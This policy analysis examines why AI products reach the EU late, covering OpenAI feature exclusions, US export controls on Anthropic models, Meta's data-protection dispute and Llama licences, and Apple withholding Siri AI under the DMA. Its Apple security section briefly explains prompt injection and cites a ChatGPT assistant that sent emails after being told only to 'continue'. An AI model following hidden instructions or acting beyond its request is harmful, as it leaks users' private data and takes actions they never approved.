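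OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that could use a web browser on its own, in the United States on 23 January 2025. On 21 February it added Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the UK, but left out the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out Operator to more countries* (2025) dates the launch in the countries left out to 13 March. People in the EU therefore waited 49 days longer than Americans. For the first 29 days, people in countries such as Japan and Brazil were waiting too. Only the last 20 days were specific to Europe, so European rules can explain at most that part. GovAI's headline figures measure delays from the US launch, so they would count a delay like this in full, even though part of it is the normal pace of an international launch.

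When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it was still preparing access for the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* shows that the company later offered the agent in every country it serves and has since retired it in favour of ChatGPT Work. ChatGPT Work was available in all supported regions when it launched in July 2026.

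OpenAI still launches individual features without Europe. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), a log of changes to its plan for companies, records several from the summer of 2026:

- Record & Replay, which turns a task that the user demonstrates on screen into a reusable skill, started on 18 June without the EU, the UK or Switzerland.
- Public publishing of websites made with ChatGPT started on 9 July without the EEA, the UK or Switzerland, although companies there could already build sites for their own staff.
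- Computer History, which keeps a record of what a user does in chosen apps and websites, started on 13 August without the same countries and reached them a week later.

OpenAI gives no reason for any of these exclusions. Data protection law may be one reason, because the excluded countries include Switzerland and the UK, which have laws similar to the GDPR but are not subject to the AI Act or the DMA. Two of the three features also record a user's activity in detail. Data protection explains the exclusion of public websites less well, since a company that hosts them takes on responsibility for what other people publish. OpenAI may also treat Europe as one region because that is easier to manage. With Operator, it grouped Switzerland with the EU but served the UK earlier, which no single law explains.

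Sometimes a product reaches Europe in a different form. OpenAI extended several features of Codex, its programming agent, to the EEA, the UK and Switzerland in June 2026. According to Fla, in *Codex expands app features in the EEA, UK, and Switzerland*, the feature that remembers personal details is off by default there. OpenAI needed to change this default but kept the same model.

The most important recent case is Dots, agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026. They work in the background for a user and can access any accounts the user connects, such as email and calendars. At first, subscribers to the consumer Pro plan in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK could not use them, but the exclusion did not cover the Business Premium plan. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to European subscribers on the Pro plan and the cheaper Plus plan, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent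 to New Users* (2026) reports. European Pro subscribers had waited 64 days, while European Plus subscribers had no extra wait because Americans on that plan gained access the same day.

The details of this delay suggest a cause other than the AI Act, although the Act remains a possible cause because the delay began after the Commission started enforcing it. The Act does not apply in Switzerland or the UK, and its requirements for the underlying model would have been the same whether OpenAI sold Dots to businesses or to private subscribers. OpenAI served business customers before private users, much as Anthropic did when it offered Claude 3 Opus through its API before its web app. A firm worried about its direct duties under data protection law might do this.

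A launch limited to the United States is also different from one that excludes only Europe. In October 2026 OpenAI let Pro subscribers in the United States exchange text messages with their Dots, and gave more US users access to a tool for connecting bank accounts. Neither feature was available outside the United States, so their absence from the EU should not count as evidence against EU law.

### How long the waits were

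| Product | First launch | Launch in the EU | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | About four months |
| Claude 3 Opus in the web app | March 2024 | May 2024 | 71 days |
| Google's AI Overviews | May 2024 | Early 2025, in eight states | About nine months |
| OpenAI's Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under three months |
| OpenAI's Operator | January 2025 | March 2025 | 49 days |
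| OpenAI's Computer History | August 2026 | August 2026 | 7 days |
| OpenAI's Dots, Pro plan | September 2026 | December 2026 | 64 days |

These cases attracted attention or left a clear record, so their average delay means little. All of the products eventually launched in Europe, although Europeans who looked for Sora in January 2025 had no launch date and could not have known it would arrive. Věra Jourová, who led the Commission's work on the GDPR, told CEPA that a product might come to Europe one or two months or half a year later than elsewhere, and she considered that delay acceptable for checking that it was safe. Only AI Overviews took more than half a year longer to reach Europe.

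Whether a few months matter depends on the product. Most people lose little by waiting two months for a video generator, but a software company that waits two months for a better agent its American competitors already use could be at a real disadvantage, particularly when a new generation of models arrives every few months. Neither GovAI's count nor the individual cases measure that disadvantage. Markeviciute's article opens by saying that data protection rules are stalling the adoption of AI in Europe, but the study examined when models became available, not how many people or companies used them.

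Whether companies delay products to make a political point is hard to test. Burke quotes Bill Echikson, a fellow at CEPA's technology programme, who thinks uncertainty about fines is the main reason for delays but that politics may also play a part. OpenAI's recent exclusions look more like caution. A company that wanted Europeans to blame a law would presumably name it, but OpenAI mentioned the exclusions in a single sentence of its release notes and ended the one for Computer History after a week. A political motive is more plausible for Google, which campaigned openly against EU rules during the AI Overviews delay, though it may equally have campaigned because it found the rules hard to follow.

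### Models that the United States held back

In 2026 some of the most capable models became unavailable to Europeans for reasons unrelated to European law. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April. According to the newsletter AI Central, the model could find and exploit software security flaws at a pace that alarmed American national security officials. Anthropic gave it only to a limited group of organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. GovAI lists similar restrictions on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 Cyber and the life sciences model GPT-Rosalind.

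Then, on 12 June, the United States Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and the widely available Claude Fable. Anthropic restored both on 1 July. These dates come from Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The withdrawal lasted 19 days, about as long as the Europe-specific part of the Operator delay, but it affected a company's best models instead of a single feature.

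GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. This is plausible for 2026, since GovAI found no European delays among the models released to the public in the first five months of that year. But European law has led a company to cut off existing users before. In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the Italian data protection authority, acting under the GDPR, ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The American barrier has also varied. Fable came back within three weeks, and GPT-6 went to paying users around the world in October. Specialised models face more lasting restrictions. In October 2026 OpenAI began offering university laboratories free ChatGPT seats with possible access to GPT-Rosalind, but only those at American universities could apply.

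Anthropic obeyed the export controls by withdrawing its models and did not carry on the same business from a country with looser rules, so none of this is regulatory arbitrage. Nor could it have avoided the controls by skipping the EU market or closing a European office, because they apply to American technology wherever the customer is. Moving the development of its next model out of American jurisdiction to sell it freely would have been arbitrage.

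In April, Anthropic limited access to Mythos because the tool was dangerous, although no law had yet required it to do so. The limit also applied to American organisations that were not on Anthropic's list. Restricted releases like this one therefore do not count as late in the EU under GovAI's method, which compares European release dates with American ones, so the finding of no delays in early 2026 covers only models that the public could use.

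## Meta: data protection law and the Llama models kept out of Europe

Meta had the highest rate of late and withheld releases among the four companies GovAI studied. It wanted to train its AI on what Europeans had posted on its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, which led to a dispute with data protection regulators from June 2024 to May 2025. During the dispute, Meta held back its chatbot, Meta AI. It also closed some of its Llama models, a family whose weights it published for others to download, to developers in the EU.

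### The plan of May 2024 and the pause in June

In *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe*, Meta announced that it would use public posts, photos and captions from users in the EU and the UK to improve its AI. Private messages were excluded, and users could object through a form. Arnal's *AI at Risk in the EU* (2025) notes that the posts went back to 2007 and that the change was due to take effect on 26 June 2024.

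On 6 June the privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, asked 11 national authorities to stop the plan urgently. Meta paused it eight days later. Axios' *Scoop* reported that regulators had ordered the pause, but *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024), a post by a Meta privacy director, attributes it to a request from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) on behalf of its European counterparts. The DPC welcomed the pause as Meta's decision. No authority had ruled that the plan was illegal. Britain's regulator, the ICO, had made a similar request, according to its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024).

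Meta and the DPC disagree about how much warning Meta had. Meta told Axios that it had briefed regulators months ahead and had addressed the little feedback it received. The DPC (2025) agrees that Meta informed it in March 2024, but says it identified "a number of issues" and passed them on to Meta. Neither says when the DPC raised its main objections.

Meta also cited the pause as its reason for holding back Meta AI. Fratta argued that without local information the assistant would offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience". This argument was about quality, since the regulators had asked Meta to delay training but had not forbidden it to launch a chatbot.

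### Consent or legitimate interest

Under the GDPR, a firm needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Arnal identifies two that could cover AI training. The first is consent, which people give beforehand, after receiving clear information, and can later withdraw. The second is legitimate interest, which lets the firm proceed without asking, though it must be able to justify its decision to a regulator and people can object.

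In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, through which national data protection authorities coordinate, applied a three-step test for legitimate interest to AI models. A firm must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and show that people's rights do not outweigh the interest. Meta could easily pass the first step because the EU's Court of Justice had confirmed in October 2024 that a purely commercial interest can qualify.

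Necessity is harder to show. Fratta argues that models trained without Europeans' posts would misunderstand regional languages, cultures and current topics. This supports using some European text, but it does not establish that Meta needed nearly two decades of posts from everyone who did not object.

The last step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. Someone who posted a holiday photo publicly in 2009 knew that strangers might see it, but could hardly have expected a company to train an AI model on it. In Meta's favour, the company had sent more than two billion notifications and emails about the plan, and Fratta stressed that a model learns patterns and does not store a database of each person's posts.

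According to Arnal, noyb argued that Meta had no legitimate interest, that "AI technology" was far too broad a purpose, and that an objection form put the burden on users. Legitimate interest lets Meta train on people's posts unless they object, and most people ignore notices telling them they can. If Meta needed consent, it would have to leave those people's posts out and would probably end up with a small and unrepresentative sample. Meta promised to exclude the data of anyone who objected before training began, but what a model has already learned is hard to remove if someone objects later.

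Arnal prefers legitimate interest because it makes the company assess the risks, whereas consent leaves users to judge a technology few of them understand. This argument is reasonable if a regulator checks the company's assessment, but weaker if the only real safeguard is a form that users must find for themselves.

Meta also complained that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. That could not make Meta's plan lawful, but it was fair to ask why regulators had intervened before Meta trained its models and not before its rivals trained theirs.

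### Why images and sound were harder than text

In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would release a multimodal Llama model, one that works with images, video and sound as well as text, "but not in the EU". It blamed the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. Axios reported that the company was concerned about complying with the GDPR when training on Europeans' data, rather than about the AI Act. Meta still planned to offer Europeans a larger, text-only Llama model.

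The missing training data cannot fully explain this choice. The pause covered written posts as well as photos, so the text model lacked that data too, and Meta still released it in the EU. Something about images and sound must have made the risk seem greater.

One likely reason is that personal details are harder to remove from photos and recordings than from text. A filter can delete many names and phone numbers from text and leave the rest usable, but blurring every face or disguising every voice destroys much of what the model should learn. Leaving out European accounts also does not keep all Europeans out of the training set, because a picture from an American account may show a tourist from Lyon who has no Facebook account and never received an objection form.

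The Board's opinion shows why this could threaten a release. If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, using the model may also be unlawful unless the model is anonymous. To count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely to identify the people in its training data or reveal their information. Arnal notes authorities may judge a public model differently from one that only employees use, because outsiders can try many more ways of extracting data. Published weights are the hardest case because the developer cannot repair or recall every copy. The opinion came five months after Meta's announcement, so it did not cause it, but it suggests that the company's worry was real.

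Meta has also faced trouble over images without a European regulator being involved. In July 2026 it launched a feature that generated pictures from public Instagram accounts, then withdrew it within days. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, report that critics, including a Hollywood union, raised privacy concerns.

### What the Llama licences excluded

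Meta carried out its July decision through the terms of Llama 3.2, released in September 2024. They give no rights in the multimodal models to individuals who live in the EU or companies whose main place of business is there. Developers in the EU could still use the text-only models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, carried the same restriction, which covered every model in that generation because all of them could process images.

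However, the terms exempt end users of products that contain the models. A company in Boston may therefore build a photo app on Llama 4 and sell it in Berlin, although a Berlin company may not build the same app. Axios had reported that the decision might also stop foreign companies from offering such products in Europe, but the licence did not go that far. The restriction mainly hurt European developers. It did little for Europeans worried about their photos, since it did not change what the models had learned.

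A licence also does little to stop people from obtaining the file. Meta can refuse downloads from European addresses on its own site, but Europeans can get around this with a virtual private network or a copy from someone elsewhere. A hobbyist may not care about the licence, but a hospital or bank is unlikely to build on a model it has no right to use, so the clause can keep Llama out of much of European business.

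Keeping the models out of Europe may not free Meta from the AI Act either. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that builds a model into a product for the EU can become the model's provider, with the legal duties that brings, if the original developer has clearly ruled out such use. The Llama terms let Europeans use products built on the models, so Meta might struggle to show that it had ruled out such use.

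### How Meta AI arrived and training began in 2025

Meta AI, which Americans had used since 2023, launched in the EU in March 2025. Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) announced a chat function in six languages for 41 European countries and attributed the delay to Europe's "complex regulatory system". BGR's *Meta AI is coming to Meta chat apps in Europe* described a text-only service without the image generation available in the United States.

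McKay, in *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*, adds that Meta had used no data from its EU users to train the assistant. This undercuts Meta's claim in June 2024 that it could not launch without training on local posts, since it launched without doing so nine months later. The assistant may have been worse as a result.

Training on the posts themselves took longer. The DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for its opinion in September 2024 and received it in December. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), published on 14 April, Meta announced that it would now train on EU adults' public posts and on their conversations with Meta AI. It also said the opinion confirmed that its original plan had been lawful. This overstates the opinion, in which the Board only set general criteria and left each case to the national authorities.

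Meta had also changed its plan and updated its written risk assessments. The DPC lists a longer notice period, an easier-to-use objection form, the removal of identifying details, and filters on the training data and the model's output. The DPC did not formally approve the revised plan, but it described Meta as responsive and required a report on the safeguards by October 2025. ICLE's *Meta Is About to Start AI Training on Public EU User Data*, an analysis from a law and economics think tank, took this to mean that the DPC did not object. It also noted that Hamburg's data protection authority had opened its own procedure.

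The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, whose national federation is a member of BEUC, made a last attempt to stop the training by asking the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order. It argued that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest and was combining data from Facebook and Instagram without the consent the DMA requires. The court refused on 23 May after a preliminary review. It gave weight to the posts already being public and to users being able to object, and it saw no breach of the DMA. Hamburg then dropped its procedure, and Meta kept its start date of 27 May.

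### The same law in the United Kingdom

Because its data protection law is so close to the EU's, the UK offers a useful comparison.

| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Meta pauses training on users' posts | June 2024 | June 2024 |
| Meta announces that it will go ahead | September 2024 | April 2025 |
| Meta AI launches | October 2024 | March 2025 |
| Multimodal Llama models | Open to developers | Closed to developers |
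| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 15 per cent | About 26 per cent |

Both regulators asked Meta to wait, and both obtained a simpler objection form and a longer period to use it. The pause lasted three months in the UK and ten in the EU. Arnal records that the ICO gave no formal approval, though she also claims that the UK quickly determined that Meta could train on the posts. The ICO told Meta what it expected and left the company responsible for complying. A Meta representative told Axios that European regulators took much longer than others to interpret existing law.

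Arnal blames the EU's structure for the delay. She counts 46 authorities that could each interpret the GDPR differently, including those of the German states and the three EEA countries outside the EU. Other authorities had overruled the DPC in earlier cases, so it had good reason to consult them before letting Meta proceed. But the formal consultation took only about three of the ten months. Nearly three months had passed before the DPC asked for the opinion, and after receiving it, Meta needed another four to revise its plan and announce a date. A stronger central board, which Arnal recommends, would probably have shortened the wait but not eliminated it.

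The comparison supports GovAI's emphasis on enforcement and clear guidance, but the EU and UK also differed in other ways that could have affected Meta's launches. Meta AI needed several languages for its EU launch but only one for the UK. The DMA, which does not apply in the UK, also restricts how Meta combines personal data in the EU. Language cannot explain why Meta excluded Europeans from some Llama models, since it offered them the text models.

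Meta may also have had a political motive. In August 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Daniel Ek of Spotify published a joint letter urging the EU to remove regulatory uncertainty for open AI models. Withholding a Llama model supported their argument. This does not show that Meta withheld it for that purpose, and the company could have been lobbying against a problem it really had.

Much of the cause appears to lie with Meta itself. GovAI found that about 15 per cent of Meta's releases were late or missing in the UK, where the regulator was friendlier, which is still more than the combined EU rate for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's use of social media posts and its habit of publishing weights that it could not take back probably both contributed. Meta also earned little directly from free Llama downloads, so a delay in one market cost it less than a delayed subscription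 would cost OpenAI.

### What the dispute changed

The pause changed what data Meta trained on, what it released and when. Meta's spokesperson confirmed that the assistant launched in March 2025 had not been trained on EU users' posts, while the company had trained on posts from other regions since Meta AI first launched. Neither Meta's announcements nor the DPC's account mentions any change in where Meta trained its models. Moving the training would not have helped, because the GDPR would still have applied.

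By the test set out earlier, none of this was regulatory arbitrage. Meta temporarily gave up European data and some European releases, then changed its plan enough for regulators to let it proceed. Llama 4 fits this account less well. Meta released the model nine days before announcing that its training plan complied with EU law, yet the model's licence still excluded European developers. Either Meta saw a risk in multimodal models that the settlement over posts had not removed, or it no longer prioritised European developers.

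### Muse in late 2026

Meta has less need for a licence clause with its newer models. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported the April 2026 release of Muse Spark, a closed model that outsiders cannot download. Meta now sells developers access to version 1.3 through an API. With a closed model, the company can block access from a country or fix a privacy flaw after release. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg promising new open models in the Muse family, which could bring back the licence problem.

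Meta's personal agent, also called Muse, can read a user's email, fill in forms and shop. As with earlier products, Meta launched it first in the United States, on 8 September 2026. Meta had postponed an April release to make the agent more secure, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). Expansión's *Muse, la IA de Meta, quiere hacer tus compras* (2026) dates the Mexican launch to 5 November and the British one to 24 November, 77 days after the American launch.

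British regulators negotiated with Meta before the launch and continued to monitor it afterwards. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) records that Meta agreed to a voluntary scheme for monitoring and reporting. LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* reports that the competition authority persuaded the company to make its consumer terms fairer. In the 2024 training dispute, the ICO likewise let Meta proceed without formally approving its plans.

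mobiFlip's *Muse* (2026) reported on 22 October that the agent had not yet reached Germany and gave no reason. At that point people in Mexico and the UK were waiting too, so the German wait was weak evidence of an obstacle in EU law. A long wait after the British launch would be stronger evidence. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) includes neither a date for the EU nor an explanation of its absence.

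The agent's design revives two questions from 2024. Meta again relies on users to object, because it uses their interactions with Muse to improve its AI unless they turn that setting off. Muse also handles information about people who have never signed up, such as the senders of emails in a connected inbox. As safeguards, Meta does not link this information to Meta accounts or train on interactions containing private messages. Reuters, as summarised by Expansión, documented cases in which the agent read encrypted personal messages and showed users conversations meant for others. A European regulator would have grounds to ask about those failures before a launch, whatever it thought of Meta's legal basis for training.

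## Apple: the duty to open its platforms and the features withheld from EU iPhones

Apple blames the DMA, rather than data protection law, for its delays in Europe. It has withheld phone and tablet features there, and its dispute with the Commission is about what it must share with rivals once it offers such a feature.

### What Apple must open, and when

The interoperability duty in Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the operating system and hardware features that its own products use. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* gives smartwatches as an example. If an Apple Watch can show a picture from an iPhone notification and let the wearer reply, a rival's watch should be able to do the same.

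The duty applies to the operating system rather than to individual apps. The European Commission decided not to designate Apple Maps under the DMA (*Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated*, 2026), yet Apple has blamed the law for postponing some of the service's location features. Those features presumably rely on functions of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, which the Commission has designated. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, is in the same position because it is built into iOS.

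A gatekeeper must comply within six months of a designation. That period ended in March 2024 for iOS and in November 2024 for iPadOS, the iPad's operating system. The Commission allows no further grace period for new features, so Apple must give rivals access to a feature from the day it launches in the EU, but not before.

The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach, or up to 20 per cent for a repeated breach. It can also impose daily penalties and, as a last resort, order the company to sell part of its business. PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple's Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe* puts Europe's share of Apple's sales at nearly 27 per cent, so a 10 per cent fine would equal more than a third of a year's European sales. Actual fines have been much smaller. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million, well under 1 per cent of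 its turnover, under the DMA over its rules for app developers.

The duty has an exception for security. A gatekeeper may take measures to protect the integrity of its system if they are justified, strictly necessary and proportionate (Bologa, 2026, *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*).

### The features Apple held back in 2024

In June 2024 Apple announced that it would keep three new features out of the EU that year. One was Apple Intelligence, a set of AI tools for tasks such as rewriting text and summarising messages. The others were iPhone Mirroring, which lets people see and control their iPhone from a Mac, and an addition to SharePlay that lets someone on a video call control another person's screen. Apple said the interoperability duty could force it to weaken the privacy and security of its products.

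Apple Intelligence reached EU iPhones at the end of March 2025, about five months after its October 2024 launch in other markets, according to Infobae. Europeans could use it on Macs in American English from October. Missing languages are therefore a weak explanation for the delay, since Apple could have offered the American English version on EU iPhones too.

Apple may have been able to launch in 2025 because the tools it had ready needed little access to other apps. The more ambitious version of Siri, which draws on personal information, was late everywhere. heise online's *Apple Intelligence* noted in March 2026 that Apple had been promising it for almost two years. MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026) reports that Apple agreed in May to pay $250 million to settle an American class action over the delay. Apple's own development problems have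 therefore delayed this version of Siri for much longer than the DMA has.

iPhone Mirroring had still not arrived in the EU by June 2026. The year before, Apple had named it among the features it had postponed because of the DMA, along with live translation through AirPods and the location features in Maps. Live translation reached the EU in December 2025. Press accounts of Apple's list do not mention SharePlay, so the status of that feature is less clear.

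Apple may find it hard to offer mirroring legally, because it would presumably have to let other companies' computers control an iPhone too. *No Siri AI in EU* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the blogger Jack Wellborn, who observes that critics who accuse Apple of spite never describe a version that would comply.

### Siri AI and the 18-month plan

Apple presented its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026. It can search a user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, and carry out tasks across several apps. The same day, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that the assistant would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with that autumn's software, and gave no later date. Developers in the EU would also be unable to test their apps with it on those devices.

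Apple said it had offered the Commission a solution called the Trusted System Agent. This software would sit between the data on a phone and a rival's assistant, so the assistant could use Siri AI's capabilities without direct access to everything on the phone. Apple would first launch Siri AI in the EU, then introduce the agent gradually over 18 months.

The Commission refused. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the next day that the decision to withhold Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA forbids a gatekeeper from launching a new product. He said Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months instead of looking for a way to comply, and that such an exemption was "not an option".

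Both descriptions of the offer are partly accurate. Apple proposed to open its system eventually, but Siri AI would have been on sale for up to a year and a half before rivals had equivalent access. Regnier is also right that the DMA does not ban Siri AI, but Apple's complaint is about the condition the law attaches to the launch, which Apple says it cannot meet safely.

The two sides also disagree about how serious the proposal was. Apple first raised the idea in November 2025, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Gruber (2026), a blogger who covers the company. An unnamed Commission official told the newspaper that contact had been limited and that Apple gave no details beyond the general concept. Gruber replies that Apple sent a team that included engineers to Brussels to ask whether the Commission would accept the agent if Apple built it. He says the Commission wanted Apple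 to build it first and would judge it after hearing from competitors. He finds Apple more credible because it spoke on the record, but Apple's statements were no more neutral than the official's.

Gruber describes a real difficulty, since Apple could spend up to two years on software for one market and then learn that it was not enough to comply. Article 8 of the DMA lets a gatekeeper ask the Commission to assess its planned measures, but the Commission may decline. Tsai is less sympathetic, noting that Apple will not tell outside developers in advance whether it would approve an app they have not built, and that its App Store does not accept apps on a promise to follow the rules later.

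Apple's handling of web browsers gave the Commission a reason to distrust such a promise. The DMA led Apple to let browsers on EU iPhones use their own engines, the software that displays web pages, instead of Apple's. Shivam reports in *Why Mozilla wants EU to challenge Apple's iPhone browser restrictions* that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, still found Apple's conditions unworkable in November 2026. Mozilla would have to release a separate app, and its users would have to move their bookmarks and passwords by hand.

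### The security argument

Apple says the Commission's reading of the DMA would give any assistant "nearly unlimited access" to a phone. An assistant could read and send messages, make purchases, open files and operate other apps without the user seeing each step. Siri AI indexes a person's communications so it can search them. In an interview quoted by Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, suggested that advertisers would use AI to get this data if Apple had to give others access to it.

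Even a careful, honest company's assistant can be dangerous, because language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them as though they came from the user. An assistant that can both read and send mail could pass on private data after opening a single malicious message. Assistants can also go wrong without an attacker. Bologa cites a researcher whose ChatGPT assistant sent emails from their account after being told only to "continue".

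A consent screen gives limited protection against this. People can understand why an assistant needs to read their calendar without being able to judge whether its maker will keep the contents safe. Apple designed the servers that Siri AI uses so that even its own administrators cannot see personal data during processing, and it publishes the software for researchers to examine. A rival assistant might send the same data to servers without these protections.

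However, Siri AI is also a language model with access to private data, and no one has found a complete defence against prompt injection. That risk is a reason to limit every assistant strictly, including Apple's, but not to give only Apple access. Tsai adds that iPhone users can already give a mail app with AI features the password to their whole account, which exposes more than letting an assistant search the messages stored on the phone. The DMA also does not exempt rivals from other laws, so an assistant maker that mishandled Europeans' messages would still be liable under the GDPR.

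### The competition argument

An assistant is much more useful if it can find the address a friend sent last week and then open the map. If only Siri AI can do this on an iPhone, a rival with a better model may still lose, because its assistant can use only what the user pastes in. Regnier said Apple's plan would have denied other assistants an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users.

A head start matters because people get used to an assistant and build up a history with it. The Commission official quoted by MacRumors thought the plan risked entrenching Siri AI for "at least two years if not more" before others could compete. That is longer than Apple's 18 months, perhaps because the official expected the agent to be late or rivals to need time to adapt to it.

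Opening the phone could also improve privacy. Bologa points out that a rival might process data on the device or collect less of it, but needs access to the same calendar and tools as Apple to compete with it on privacy. Amy Worrall, whom Tsai quotes, says the EU starts from the rule that a gatekeeper may not treat itself as more trustworthy than everyone else and impose that judgement on its users.

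It isn't clear that the Trusted System Agent would have given rivals an equal chance. Kyle Howells, another developer quoted by Tsai, imagines asking an assistant for directions to the place where a friend suggested swimming. If the assistant isn't allowed to read the messages, Apple's software has to find the right one for it. Finding that message is the part that takes intelligence, so a rival's answers could be only as good as Apple's search.

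The refusal also harms competition. Rival assistants have not gained deeper access to EU iPhones since June, because Apple has launched nothing it must share. Europeans have neither Siri AI nor a rival with the same powers, and developers in the EU must plan their apps without knowing what Siri AI will do. The Commission's position benefits Europeans only if it eventually leads to a more open launch or stops Apple from gaining a lead that would be hard to reverse.

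### What the Commission required of Google

Google took a different course with Android, which the DMA also covers. It offered its assistant, Gemini, to Europeans, and the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must share. The resulting decision of 16 July 2026 does not bind Apple, but it is the best indication of what Apple might have to provide.

Bologa describes 11 features that Google must open to rival AI services. Google must open six of them, including data from the microphone, camera and screen, to any app without requiring certification. For the other five, which include central access to app data and operating apps through simulated taps, Google may set objective conditions and require certification by Google or an approved independent body. Google's own services must meet the same conditions. Users can opt out of certification for a service they choose, and Google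 warns that scammers could exploit this. Google has appealed.

The decision partly supports Apple's account of the Commission's demands, because any app with the user's consent could follow what happens on the screen without a prior security check. But Apple's claim that it would have to open its system "without the essential protections" is overstated if the Commission would treat it like Google. The powers to act inside other apps can be subject to certification, and Google may suspend an assistant where evidence points to severe and immediate harm. Gruber still doesn't believe Apple would accept such terms, and he objects in particular to letting rivals' software run in the background without restriction.

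### Why Macs in the EU have Siri AI

Apple's decision did not cover every device, which makes it possible to test the cause.

| Device | System | Designated under the DMA | Siri AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | iOS | Yes | No |
| iPad | iPadOS | Yes | No |
| Apple Watch | watchOS | No | No |
| Mac | macOS | No | Yes |
| Vision Pro headset | visionOS | No | Yes |

Apple withheld Siri AI from the systems the Commission has designated and offered it on the others, except the Watch, which can run Siri AI only when paired with an iPhone that also has it.

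This is strong evidence that the DMA is the cause. The GDPR and the AI Act protect Mac and iPhone users in the EU equally, and a shortage of languages or servers would affect Macs too, so none of these explains the difference. The list of countries also fits, because Apple excluded only the 27 member states, whereas OpenAI has often also left out Norway, Switzerland and the UK, where data protection law is the same as the EU's or similar.

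The table does not show why Apple responded to the DMA as it did, because the pattern would be the same whether Apple feared for its users' data, wanted to keep rivals away from its most valuable product, or wanted Europeans to blame the law.

Critics use the Mac launch against Apple's security argument. Pixel Envy notes that macOS is relatively unrestricted and that people can already run other companies' assistants on it, with the risks that brings. The launch shows that Apple will put Siri AI on a system where other assistants have wide access to a user's files, so it cannot regard such access as unacceptable everywhere. This does not make Apple's position contradictory, since no law forces it to give rivals Siri AI's powers on a Mac.

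Europeans can therefore use the assistant and the models behind it on a computer but not on a phone. Apple did not have to move any training to withhold the iPhone version, and Regnier pointed out that Google's technology powers Siri AI anyway.

Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* reports that Apple has also kept Siri AI and its other new AI features out of China, where it must first satisfy regulators. Earlier Apple Intelligence tools had not officially launched there by March 2026 either, though heise online reports that they once went live by mistake without a licence from Beijing. Apple does not need permission to launch Siri AI in the EU, as it does in China, but it would have to share the assistant's access to the phone after launch.

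### Whether Apple is bargaining

Several things support the accusation in the title of Notebookcheck's *Apple uses Siri AI as anti-EU propaganda, wants to force DMA exemption*. Apple named the DMA in the headline of its announcement, whereas OpenAI has usually mentioned its European exclusions without giving a reason. Consumers then sent EU officials hundreds of emails accusing them of denying Europeans a new technology. Apple promised to keep working on a European launch, but Joswiak said none of its engineers were currently working on ways to open Siri AI to competitors. If Apple expected to solve the problem by engineering, it would probably have kept some of them on it.

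In September 2025, while the Commission was consulting on its first review of the DMA, Apple published a statement on the law's effects on EU users. Apple called for the DMA's repeal and warned that it might have to stop shipping some products to the EU, but it did not threaten to leave Europe. The Commission has said that it will not repeal or change the law in response to Apple's complaints, according to Business Standard (2026).

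Apple has since withheld a device from the EU as well as software. In October 2026 it announced HomeView, a smart-home display, for the United States, the UK, Australia, Canada, India and New Zealand, but not for the EU, as finanzen.at's *Kein EU-Start für Apples neues Smarthome-Display* (2026) reports. Much of the world outside the EU must wait too, so HomeView is weaker evidence than Siri AI. But Ireland was left off the list even though it is an English-speaking market like most of the countries on it.

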